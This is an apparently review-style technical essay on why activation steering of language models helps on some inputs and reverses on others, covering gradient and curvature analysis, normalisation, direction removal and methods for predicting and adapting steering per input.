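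Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English text. They inserted falsehoods about 25 facts into five kinds of prompt each, for instance by asking for the population of London while calling it the capital of France. The model went along with the falsehood, or otherwise answered wrongly, on 29 of the 125 prompts. On 25 of those 29, the true answer appeared among the top candidates when they translated the model's intermediate activations into words.

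For each of these 25 prompts, they removed the direction for the false word across a band of late layers, and two people judged the new answers without knowing which direction had been removed. Eleven answers became correct, five improved in part, six stayed the same and three got worse. Removing a random direction changed the text of seven answers but corrected none. Removing the direction for the true word was a tougher control because it changed the text of 12, and it also corrected none. The judges initially counted 13 and 11 corrections, so the total is uncertain by one or two.

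On a right-or-wrong scale, the average effect is 11/25, or +0.44. This average does not reflect the three answers that got worse, because they were wrong both before and after the intervention. In those three cases the model stopped giving any useful answer, so reporting only the change in accuracy would omit the intervention's main harm.

Davide and Collovà removed a different direction for each false word, unlike Jalal-Kamali. Their 44% is therefore the success rate of a method for choosing directions, not the share of inputs on which one direction works.

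The removal affected more than those 11 prompts, changing 22 of the 25 texts. In a separate check on 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, removing the true word's direction eliminated that word from 99 answers, compared with 3 for a random direction. These directions thus seem to control fairly reliably whether a particular word appears. But a wrong answer becomes right only if the true word also replaces the false one, which probably depends on how strongly the model favours other candidates. Part of the concentration therefore comes from scoring whether the answer becomes right, which requires more than removing the false word.

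### Finding out why only some inputs respond

A minority of inputs may account for the average effect for several reasons. They may lie near a boundary between answers, so that an intervention applied to all inputs changes the model's answer on these. The model may process them with a mechanism it uses only for one kind of input. Or they may be a few prompts with an odd format or an ambiguous word, on which the model's output changes for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. The table lists the results that would favour each explanation.

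| Check | Inputs near a boundary | Rare mechanism | A few unusual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in margin | Similar on most inputs | Large on one kind of input | Large on isolated prompts |
| Stronger push | Many more answers change | Few other kinds of input respond | Few other prompts respond |
| Leaving out the suspected group | Other inputs still shift | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect disappears |
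| New prompts of the same kind | Change if they start near the boundary | Mostly respond | Mostly do not respond |

Testing new prompts can distinguish a rare mechanism from a few unusual prompts, but leaving out the prompts with the largest effects can't, because the average falls in both cases. More than one explanation can also be true. For instance, a rare mechanism might change the answer only on those of its inputs that start near a decision boundary.

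Resampling the prompts shows how much the average depends on a few of them. Suppose steering shifts the margin by +60 on one prompt and by +0.4 on each of the other 99, for an average of about +1. A bootstrap sample of 100 draws misses the extreme prompt 37% of the time, and the average is then +0.4. Another 37% of samples include it once and average about +1, and 18% include it twice and average about +1.6. A histogram of the averages therefore has separate peaks, which a confidence interval alone would not show.

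The unit of resampling matters when prompts are related. For example, a dataset might contain 20 facts with five wordings each, and the direction might work on all ten prompts about two of the facts and on no others. If the experimenter resamples single prompts, about one sample in 38,000 contains no responsive prompt. If they resample whole facts, 12% of samples contain none, which more fairly reflects what two facts can establish. Hossain and colleagues resampled by subject when they evaluated a detector of conflicting facts, and Davide and Collovà compared their kinds of prompt fact by fact for the same reason.

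Leaving out one prompt at a time works well for margins. In the first example, removing the +60 prompt lowers the average from about +1 to +0.4. The method is nearly useless for yes-or-no outcomes, because each input adds at most one to the count. In the Minerva experiment, leaving out any one prompt moves the correction rate from 44% to either 42% or 46%. For these outcomes, it is better to leave out whole groups of prompts, such as all those about one fact or in one format.

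For Minerva, the obvious group is the 18 prompts that assume a falsehood while asking about something else. The other seven prompts are spread over four other formats, which is too few to tell whether the removal works outside the false-assumption format. Davide and Collovà limit their causal claim to that format.

**New prompts of the same kind** provide the strongest test, but the experimenter needs to define "the same kind" before seeing the results. If the responsive prompts all seem to involve medicine, the experimenter can write 50 new medical prompts and 50 others with similar starting margins, then apply the original direction at the original strength. If the effect comes from a rare medical mechanism, the shifts should be larger on the medical prompts. If the margins aren't matched, the model might change its answers more often on medical prompts only because they start closer to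 the boundary.

Jalal-Kamali's swapped halves come close to such a test. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and removing them stopped most of the derailed answers in both halves, so a few odd requests can't explain the effect. But all 100 requests came from the same collection, so the result may not extend to requests written in another style.

Ding and Zhang found that a classifier trained on activations from one question template reached an accuracy of at least 0.95 on that template but averaged only 0.67 on the others. So if a direction fails on reworded prompts, the experimenter should compute a new one from prompts in the new wording before concluding that the mechanism is absent there.

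## Why one direction acts differently on different inputs

Steering adds the same vector to every input's activation, so any difference between inputs in its effect on the logits must come from the original activation and from what the later layers compute from the sum.

### The gradient formula

For a small strength α, the per-input effect depends on the gradient gᵢ, the list of how fast the logit difference changes with each entry of the activation, which one backward pass through the model computes:

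Δᵢ ≈ α(gᵢ · v) = α|gᵢ||v| cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the gradient and the steering vector. Within one experiment, α and |v| are the same for every input. The effects can still differ in size, because the output is more sensitive to the activation on some inputs than on others, and in sign, because the angle can exceed 90°. They are equal only if gᵢ · v is the same for every input. The gradients themselves may differ, as long as they differ only at right angles to v.

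Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the same approximation for all the logits at once, as αJ(h)v. Each row of the Jacobian matrix J(h) is the gradient of one token's logit. Steering is more consistent across contexts when the direction of J(h)v varies less. Duan measures this consistency by the average cosine similarity between each context's change in logits and the mean change.

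Averaging the formula over inputs gives

A ≈ α(ḡ · v)

where ḡ is the mean gradient. The average effect therefore depends only on ḡ, while the spread depends on how much the individual gradients vary along v. Both grow in proportion to α, so within the range where the approximation holds, a stronger push does not change which inputs reverse. If gᵢ · v followed a bell curve across inputs, a reversal rate of a third, like the pooled rate that Braun and colleagues found, would put its mean only 0.43 standard deviations above zero.

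### Larger pushes

The gradient changes as the activation moves, so a larger push needs a second term:

Δᵢ ≈ α(gᵢ · v) + ½α²(vᵀHᵢv)

Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives, and vᵀHᵢv is the rate at which the slope along v changes. If the two terms have opposite signs, the effect crosses zero at α = −2(gᵢ · v) / (vᵀHᵢv). The two invented inputs below both have gᵢ · v = 1 and differ only in curvature:

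| Strength | Effect with curvature −0.1 | Effect with curvature −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.95 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +1.8 | +1 |
| 4 | +3.2 | 0 |
| 6 | +4.2 | −3 |

At strength 1 the inputs look much alike, and at strength 6 one of them has reversed.

Running the model with both +α and −α separates the gradient and curvature terms. Only the gradient term changes sign with α, so half the difference between the two effects is the gradient term and half their sum is the curvature term. Curvature cannot explain the reversals that Tan and colleagues found, because they fitted each slope over strengths that were symmetrical around zero, which cancels the curvature term exactly. Their negative slopes must come from gᵢ · v or from cubic and other odd terms. Braun and colleagues used a single strength, so curvature could have contributed to their count.

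At any strength α, the effect is exactly α times the average of the gradient's dot product with v along the straight path from h to h + αv. To estimate how much each part of the model contributes, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, approximates this average with evenly spaced points along the path.

It is hard to say in general where the straight-line approximation stops working. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports roughly linear effects on behaviour for strengths between −1 and 1, tapering off outside that range. But a strength of 1 means different things in different studies, and a smooth aggregate curve can hide inputs for which the effect stops being linear at smaller strengths.

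Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that curvature is the main reason steering is fragile. They studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they chose a target token that signals it and used the token's negative log-probability as the loss. They computed the loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts, and found the 15 directions with the strongest curvature. These directions accounted for only 1–5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector, so removing its components along them barely changed its direction (cosine similarity stayed above 0.974).

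The subtraction nevertheless improved the generated text in all 25 comparisons. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. Plain steering towards refusal lowered this rate to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%.

This is good evidence that a small component can ruin a direction, but weaker evidence that curvature causes reversals on individual inputs. A negative log-probability curves even when every logit changes linearly, and Azizi and colleagues note that the term responsible for this typically dominates their matrix. That term disappears for a logit difference, so their analysis provides little evidence about reversals measured that way. Their matrix is also averaged over prompts, so it cannot show how curvature differs between them.

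They report that steering along the high-curvature component alone reversed 53% to 100% of inputs, but they count an input as reversed whenever the target token ends up less probable than an opposing one, apparently without subtracting the unsteered difference. By the same count, random vectors reversed 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, when we would expect about half. On many inputs, the target token was probably already less probable than the opposing one before steering.

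### Normalisation

Before each attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, the model rescales a copy of the activation to a standard size. A vector of fixed length therefore matters less when the activation is long. Suppose v has length 5 and lies at right angles to two activations, one of length 10 and one of length 50. After rescaling the sums to length one, their components along v are

5 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.45 and 5 / √(50² + 5²) = 0.10

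The next block registers a change about 4.5 times as large on the short activation, although the experimenter added exactly the same vector.

The effect of adding v also depends on its angle to the activation. Any part of v that points along the activation only makes it longer, and rescaling undoes that. If the activation already promotes the behaviour, rescaling the lengthened activation can shrink that existing contribution by more than v adds, which would reverse the effect.

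Activation lengths differ between models and layers. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) needed strengths of 5–25 to steer verb tense and aspect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 100–250 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and suggests Qwen's longer activations as one explanation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) accounts for such differences by making the added vector's length a fixed fraction of each activation's length.

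Activation lengths probably differ much less between inputs at the same layer than between layers or models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that the first token of a prompt has unusual activation lengths in Llama and Qwen models, but that lengths are nearly constant across generated tokens in most instruction-tuned models. Gemma models vary more. Normalisation is a good explanation for why a steering strength doesn't carry over from one model or layer to another. Within a single experiment, it is more likely to change the size of some effects than to reverse a third of them.

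### Removal

Removing a direction of length one, u, subtracts whatever component the activation has along it, so to first order

Δᵢ ≈ −(hᵢ · u)(gᵢ · u)

The effect can vary even if the model is equally sensitive to the direction on every input. In this invented example, gᵢ · u is always 0.5:

| Input | Component along u | Adding 2u | Removing the component | Setting it to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
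| First | 6 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Second | 1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Third | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Average | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Steering has the same effect on all three inputs here. Removing the direction has six times as much effect on the first input as on the second, and the opposite effect on the third. The third input's component along the direction is negative, so deleting it moves the activation towards the behaviour.

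Zero is an arbitrary place to put every input, since the typical activation may lie far from it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the component from a reference activation μ instead:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · u)u

If μ is the mean activation of the test inputs, this operation gives the last column of the table. Its average effect is exactly zero, even though it affects every input. The experimenter's choice of reference point therefore partly determines which inputs count as reversed under removal.

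Removing an activation's component along a direction can work better than subtracting a fixed amount. When *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* subtracted a full vector for the original tense as well as adding one for the new tense, performance fell by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Removing only the component along the original tense's direction avoided most of the loss. A fixed subtraction probably overshoots on activations that have little of that component.

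### Gates and competing routes

Later layers contain many thresholds. A simple MLP unit outputs zero when its input is negative and outputs the input unchanged when it is positive. If steering raises that input by 1, the output rises by 1 on a prompt where the input started at 2, but stays at zero where it started at −3. A second unit, active on different prompts, might respond to the same direction but push the answer the other way. So gᵢ · v changes with the context even though the steering vector is the same.

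*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) demonstrates this dependence with a controlled task. Shu gave GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B short statements, such as that Lina is red and Niko is blue, then asked about one of the two people. At a middle layer, the activations contained a direction that in effect represented whether the two attributes matched. A direction computed from one set of names carried over well to new names, capturing 80–89% of this signal's squared size.

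Shu tested the direction's effect on the answer by pushing activations further along it, adding the direction when the attributes matched and subtracting it when they differed. Shu then measured how strongly the model preferred the attribute of the person in the question to that of the other person. If gᵢ · v were the same under every combination of attributes and question, this push would have no first-order effect on the preference. In Qwen, the same vector at the same strength raised the preference by about 0.0030 logits on one set of prompts and lowered it by about 0.0022 on another, and neither 95% interval included zero. In Llama, the push raised the preference on both sets.

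The sign of the effect depended on more than the vector, since it reversed in Qwen between the two sets. The prompts, the answer words or both could have caused the reversal, because the answer words also differed (orange and purple in one set, red and blue in the other).

To find out how the effect reached the output, Shu held selected late attention layers, late MLP layers or both at their unsteered outputs, and calculated how much of the effect travelled by each route. This used a slightly different version of the vector, fitted to each group of prompts. The table gives the change in preference per unit of push, in thousandths of a logit:

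| Route through the selected layers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | +4.17 | −0.69 |
| Attention only | +4.20 | −12.68 |
| MLP only | −2.54 | −0.07 |
| Attention and MLP | −0.63 | +6.01 |
| Total, before rounding | +5.19 | −7.43 |

In Llama, the route through both kinds of layer cancels almost half of what attention alone transmits. When a net effect is the difference between larger opposing contributions, a modest change in one can reverse its sign. Normalisation mattered less here. Fixing the scale at the final normalisation changed the totals to +6.07 and −7.66 but did not change their signs.

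These effects are a few thousandths of a logit, whereas the average effects on the most steerable multiple-choice datasets were above 2 logits. The experiment shows that context can determine the sign of a direction's effect, but not how many of the larger reversals arise this way.

Models can also counteract steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question while the steering was still active. These explicit restarts occurred at a rate of 3.8%, and less often in smaller models. They would remove the steering effect from some long answers but not others. However, they are too rare to account for much of the variation, and they can't occur when the outcome is a single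 token's score.

### Averages of several directions

The explanations so far apply even if v is a good direction for the concept, but a difference of means may mix several directions. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the difference of means is the fixed shift v that minimises the average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊, where h₊ and h₋ are the activations of an example with and without the behaviour. They add that this does not guarantee the best result for every sample.

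A steering vector that is optimal by this criterion can still point the wrong way for some inputs. Suppose three quarters of the examples need a shift of (2, 0) and the rest need (−2, 1). The optimal vector is the mean, (1, 0.25). Its dot product with (−2, 1) is −1.75, so steering moves the activations for the last quarter away from their targets.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* offers a way to recognise a mixture of this kind. The study has a difference vector for every combination of question and instructions, and compares two averages:

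granularity = mean cosine similarity within a question / mean cosine similarity over all pairs

A value near 1 means that the direction is about as stable across questions as within one. A high value means that different instructions produce similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question. Better instructions can fix inconsistency within a question, but differences between questions are harder to fix because even a precisely estimated average is a compromise between different directions.

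Over 20 concepts in three models, higher granularity was moderately correlated with lower steering scores (r = −0.46), using the best score for each concept from an extensive search over layers and strengths. This fits the idea that rotating directions make steering uneven. But the scores are averages over questions, so they don't show whether the inputs with the most rotated directions are the ones that respond badly.

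### Directions the output does not use

A direction may also capture the concept accurately at a layer where the model has not yet converted it into a form that affects the next token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from an earlier layer, and measures the share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first. This measure needs no training and is high only if the information already lines up with the model's output.

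Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers each, matched for format and size. For each family, Billa compared the measure at its best layer with the most that steering raised the target token's probability. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models. In Llama-8B, steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 for prompts about continents. Families about odd and even numbers mostly had measures below 0.05, and steering typically raised the target's probability by less than 0.01 for them.

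A trained linear classifier could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, from the first to the last, but steering at early layers had no effect. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found a similar gap in multilingual models, where a classifier could detect negation over a much wider range of layers than the range where adding the negation direction worked best.

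Part of Billa's correlation comes from families with a measure of zero, which hardly moved. Among families above 0.1, the correlation stayed at 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. Two families were exceptions to the correlation. An odd-or-even family scored 0.27, but when Billa passed its steering vector through the output matrix, "odd" ranked only 13,440th among the tokens the vector favoured. A gender family scored 0.50 and its vector did favour "she", but that word already had a probability of about 0.4, which Billa thinks left little room for improvement.

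These results compare concepts, so they are only indirectly relevant to single inputs. Part of a steering vector's effect reaches the output directly through the residual stream and, apart from rescaling, changes a logit difference by the same amount on every input. The rest depends on how later layers respond. A direction aligned with the output should therefore affect logits more uniformly than one that relies on further processing, although Billa did not measure how much effects vary between prompts.

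One of Billa's results suggests that alignment differs between inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, across five broader families, the correct token ranked first at the best layer for 47–95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but for at most 17% of those it got wrong. The relevant information may be least aligned with the output on the prompts that most need steering.

### A separate axis for each input

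In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute a separate axis for each prompt by subtracting its ordinary activation from its activation when an added instruction requires the concept. Any general steering vector has a part along this axis, which moves the output towards the concept, and a part at right angles to it. Gao and colleagues summarise the second part by its position in a plane around the axis. At some angles in the plane, this part helps the concept appear, and at others it delays or suppresses the concept.

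For small pushes, the gradient formula explains much of this. The effect of adding a vector is the gradient's dot product with the vector's component along the axis, plus the gradient's dot product with the perpendicular component. As the perpendicular component rotates in its plane, the second product is positive for half the angles and negative for the other half. Two inputs with the same axis can have different gradients, so the same vector can have a positive effect on one and a negative effect on the other.

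Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Llama-2-7B. Shrinking the perpendicular part of the steering vector made the concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the text coherent for longer, so the perpendicular part does not behave like harmless noise. Across pairs of prompts, they found no statistically significant correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of the prompts' axes and the similarity of the strengths at which the concept first appeared.

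They conclude that the helpful angles can't be inferred from a prompt's axis, and attribute the variation to the geometry of the model's representations rather than to badly made vectors. A proof supports this by showing that if a model has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis, and the same steering vector can have opposite effects on those mixtures.

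The null correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because another model judged when the concept had appeared, and errors in those judgements would pull any correlation towards zero. The proof is sound, but it applies only to someone who knows nothing beyond the axis and the steering vector. An experimenter also has the full activation and the model's weights, and can use them to compute the gradient, which gives the sign of the effect for a small push. The result therefore supports calling the effect "unpredictable from the axis", but it doesn't establish the "intrinsic source of uncertainty" that Gao and colleagues describe.

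### Whether variation counts against linear representation

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. According to Ostermann and colleagues, Park and colleagues formalized it in 2024 to cover both reading a concept with a linear classifier and changing it by steering. People who argue about the hypothesis often mean different things by it. A modest version requires only that a concept's strength can be read along some line. An ambitious version also requires that moving an activation along that line changes the concept in the output by a similar amount in every context, without affecting unrelated concepts.

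The best argument against the ambitious version is that better estimates haven't removed the variation. Directions computed from a few hundred examples hardly change when more examples are added, and their effects still reverse on many inputs. Braun's prompt formats whose difference vectors agreed closely did no better overall. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* interprets scattered difference vectors as a sign that a constant shift poorly approximates whatever transformation would produce the behaviour. Directions also rotate between questions even when different instructions agree on each question, which supports that reading.

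Another argument is geometric, since a d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Gao and colleagues give the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where changing one must disturb another. Park and colleagues prove that steering leaves the probabilities of other concepts unchanged if concept directions are orthogonal and the experimenter steers along the true direction of the target concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues drop these assumptions and derive that steering with a difference of means can also change the other concepts' probabilities.

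Finally, a direction can detect a concept almost perfectly and still suppress it, as in the attention heads that Torop and colleagues studied. Shu's vector carried over to new names but had opposite effects on two sets of prompts. Both directions represent their concepts well, so a failure to find the right direction can't explain these effects.

The other side can reply that most steering studies never find the best direction or use it in the best place. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* points out that even if a concept has its own direction, an estimate from a finite set of examples will include other factors that happen to accompany the concept. Azizi and colleagues found that two vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.974 had opposite average effects on refusal in Qwen, so even a small error in estimating a direction could reverse its average effect.

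The choice of layer and strength adds to the problem. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* argues that a useful single direction often exists but takes extensive searching to find. Its search procedure starts with layers where the difference vectors agree, which reduced the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score by about 40%. Researchers who use the same layer for every concept could easily conclude that a direction doesn't exist when they have only chosen a bad setting. Billa also cites work from Anthropic that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with causal effects on its behaviour, so linear steering is not limited to small models. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice.

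Both replies about estimation rely on average scores, though, and an average can be high even when the effect is reversed on many inputs. The defenders have shown that better directions and settings raise the average, but not that they make the effect similar across inputs.

Steering effects can vary even when a concept has a true direction at one layer and the experimenter has estimated it well, because the later layers can respond to that direction differently depending on the context. This explanation fits Shu's experiment better than a false hypothesis or a bad estimate does. The gradient formula makes such variation unsurprising, because gᵢ describes everything between the steered layer and the output, and most of that is nonlinear. Variation in steering effects is therefore weak evidence against the modest version of the hypothesis, but strong evidence against the ambitious version's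 claim that a direction has a similar effect in every context. Few of these researchers claim more than that. Gao and colleagues keep concepts as fixed linear directions and drop only the requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal, and Azizi and colleagues describe their results as a refinement.

To help determine how much of the variation is due to bad estimates, an experimenter could optimise a single vector for equal effects on a set of training inputs, instead of averaging activations, and then test it on new inputs. The new inputs are necessary because a vector can fit the training inputs whatever the model represents. With 500 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the gradients gᵢ will almost always be linearly independent, so some vector v gives gᵢ · v = 1 for all 500. If reversals became rare on new inputs, the difference of means was a poor estimate of a direction that does exist.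 If they stayed common despite plenty of training inputs, a better method of finding a single vector would probably not fix them, and the intervention itself would have to change with the input.

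## Predicting which inputs respond and adjusting the intervention

Adapting steering to each input requires knowing how that input will respond. When the answer is a single token, measuring the effect takes so little compute that predicting it has little benefit. Prediction is most useful for free text, where measuring the effect means generating a whole answer at every steering strength and having a judge label each one.

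### Success rates in 1.4 million answers

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASTEER, a dataset of 1.4 million steered answers. The team combined 150 concepts with 50 everyday instructions and steered three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used two directions for each concept, a difference of means applied at 45 strengths and a trained linear classifier's direction applied at 18. A third of the concepts are surface features, such as emojis or upper-case text. The others range from habits of discourse, such as asking a clarifying question, to personas and topics.

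A language model gave each answer one of three labels:

- Under-steered: the answer is coherent but lacks the concept.
- Successful: the answer is coherent and shows the concept.
- Over-steered: the answer no longer addresses the prompt.

On a sample of 600 answers, these labels agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Fan and colleagues left out every pair of prompt and concept for which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. Steering couldn't remove the concept from any of the remaining answers, so ASTEER can't reveal reversals. If steering pushed the model away from a concept, the label would be "under-steered", the same as if steering had no effect.

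Steering usually failed. With a difference of means, it succeeded on 16.1% of answers in Llama, 18.7% in Qwen and 22.2% in Gemma. With the classifier's direction, the rates were 18.4%, 10.7% and 23.2%. Surface features were the hardest to steer, at 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for the other concepts.

These rates pool all the strengths, so they understate how many prompts steering can work on. If a concept appeared on every prompt at nine of the 45 strengths and at none of the others, the success rate would be 20%, even though steering can work on every prompt.

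As the strength increased, under-steered answers steadily became rarer and over-steered ones more common. The success rate rose, then fell, and was low even at its peak. This could mean that many prompt-concept pairs never respond, or that they respond at different strengths, so no single strength suits most of them.

The strengths that worked varied widely between concepts. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths, while others could be steered successfully across a wide range. Prompts also differed, but less, so when time is limited it makes sense to tune the strength for each concept before tuning it for each prompt.

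Prompts can still matter even though average success rates differ less between prompts than between concepts. An average over 150 concepts can hide combinations that work unusually well or badly. For example, steering a paper summary might work well for a formal tone and badly for jokes, while the opposite holds for a party invitation, yet both prompts could have the same average success rate. The comparison also partly reflects which prompts and concepts went into the dataset, since the 50 prompts are all ordinary instructions, whereas the concepts range from emojis to legal caution.

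### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues then built SteerBoost, which predicts the label without generating the full answer. The steered model writes up to six tokens, and the unsteered model then processes the same tokens, so their activations differ only because of the steering. SteerBoost compares the activations at four token positions and seven layers. It mainly measures how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector and how much of the change in activation follows that vector. A classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, predicts the label from these measurements.

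Macro-F1 summarises how good the predictions are. For each label, precision is the share of predictions of that label that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The label's F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three labels. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that always predicts the same label scores at most a third.

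Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and tested it on new prompts for those concepts and on the remaining 30 concepts. For difference-of-means steering, it scored about 0.8 on the training concepts and 0.7 on the others. It correctly classified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful answers as under-steered. The first two tokens supplied over three quarters of the information the decision trees used.

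SteerBoost also receives the steering strength and the length of the steering vector, and neither depends on the prompt. Fan and colleagues tested how well these two numbers predict the outcome on their own:

| Macro-F1, difference of means | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar concepts, all measurements | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Familiar concepts, strength and length only | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
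| New concepts, all measurements | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| New concepts, strength and length only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

In Llama, a predictor given no information about the prompt does almost as well as the full version on concepts seen in training. The classifier can probably identify the concept from the vector's length, then use the strengths that worked for that concept in training. This shortcut is much less useful for new concepts, where the activations improve predictions more. Even there, much of the score could come from distinguishing weak interventions from strong ones. To show that SteerBoost can identify which prompts respond, a test would have to hold the concept and strength fixed and vary only the prompt.

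SteerBoost is useful for finding a strength that works. Fan and colleagues used it to rank the available strengths for each pair of prompt and concept, then generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This found a working strength for about 98% as many pairs as trying every strength did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It also did much better than reusing the strength that worked best on the training prompts for the same concept, partly because it had up to 20 attempts instead of one.

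### Four kinds of failure on single prompts

Billa examined prompts on which steering had failed, meaning that the target token did not become the model's top choice. For each one, Billa took five measurements at the layer best aligned with the output, then grouped the prompts with a clustering algorithm. One measurement, sensitivity, is how much a small random push to the activation changes the logits. The percentages below are ranges over three families of prompts.

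| Failure type | Share of failures | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | Activation has a negative component along the steering direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Measurements match those of successful prompts |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | High sensitivity, activation far from the group's centre |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low sensitivity, small component along the direction |

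Billa attributes the "wrong direction" failures to missing knowledge, because the model does not seem to encode the concept on those prompts, but this interpretation is doubtful. The correct answer to the prompts Billa steered was something other than the target, so we would expect many of them to have a negative component along a direction that points towards the target. A negative component also describes where the activation starts, but the sign of a small push's effect depends on the gradient. Steering may have moved the model's output the intended way on these prompts, but not far enough to change the top choice.

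The "indistinguishable" group is more informative about the limits of prediction, because no rule based on these five measurements could reliably separate its prompts from the successes. The correct token usually ranked between second and fifth in these cases, so a slightly different threshold for success might have changed the label. For the other types, the table gives the share of failures with each signature, but predicting failure also requires knowing how many successful prompts have the same signature.

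The measurements in Billa's table come from the activation and small random pushes, so an experimenter could take them before adding the steering vector. Other predictors also work before steering, but most of them apply to whole datasets or concepts:

| Predictor | Steering needed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and separation of training activations | None | Which datasets steer well |
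| Alignment with the model's output | None | Which concepts and layers steer well |
| Gradient along the steering direction | None | Sign and size of a small push's effect on one input |
| SteerBoost | Up to six tokens | Label for one prompt, concept and strength |

Braun and colleagues developed the dataset predictors, and Billa developed the output-alignment test. Billa's rule of thumb is to expect negligible effects if the correct token ranks first on fewer than 5% of prompts at every layer, and workable steering if it ranks first on more than 10% at some layer. Testing a small model can often replace testing a larger one, since alignment in Qwen-1.5B predicted steering in Llama-8B with a rank correlation of 0.85.

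The gradient is the only predictor that gives the sign of the effect on a single input without steering the model. It requires a differentiable output measure, such as a logit difference.

### Changing the strength for each input

A fixed vector might fail on individual prompts because a constant shift is too simple or, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also suggests, because the prompts need different strengths. *FineSteer* (2026) describes a remedy for each problem within one framework, where a function maps the input's activation to the vector the experimenter adds. Ordinary steering is the special case where the function returns the same vector for every input.

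Contextual Linear Activation Steering keeps the direction d and lets the activation determine the strength:

h′ = h + (c · h + b)d

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the vector c and the number b separately for each layer. For each task, they use ten prompts with example answers that show the desired behaviour, and train c and b to make the model more likely to produce those answers. The strength varies between tokens as well as between prompts, and can be negative.

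They tested four models on 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and refusing unsafe requests. With difference-of-means directions, the average accuracy over tasks changed as follows:

| Model | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.8% | 58.6% |

The gains varied widely by task. With a different method of extracting the direction, learned strengths raised accuracy by 34 points on step-by-step reasoning and 1.5 points on positive sentiment, but lowered it by almost 5 points on elaborate vocabulary, so for some behaviours one strength evidently suits most inputs.

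It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting the strength to each input. The fixed method used one strength for all layers, chosen by trying several values. The learned method could also give each layer its own typical strength, and it was trained directly on example answers. In Llama-3.1-8B it had about 131,000 adjustable parameters, compared with one for the fixed method. These advantages could raise accuracy even if the strength hardly varied between inputs.

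The results are average accuracies, so they don't show whether fewer inputs reversed. In principle they could have. For a small push at one layer, the effect is approximately

Δᵢ ≈ (c · hᵢ + b)(gᵢ · d)

which is positive on every input if the learned strength always has the same sign as gᵢ · d. But a higher average is also compatible with new failures on prompts where the fixed strength had worked.

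Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, has a more modest aim, which is to leave inputs alone when they don't need steering. For an added vector, the rule is

h′ = h + λp(h)v

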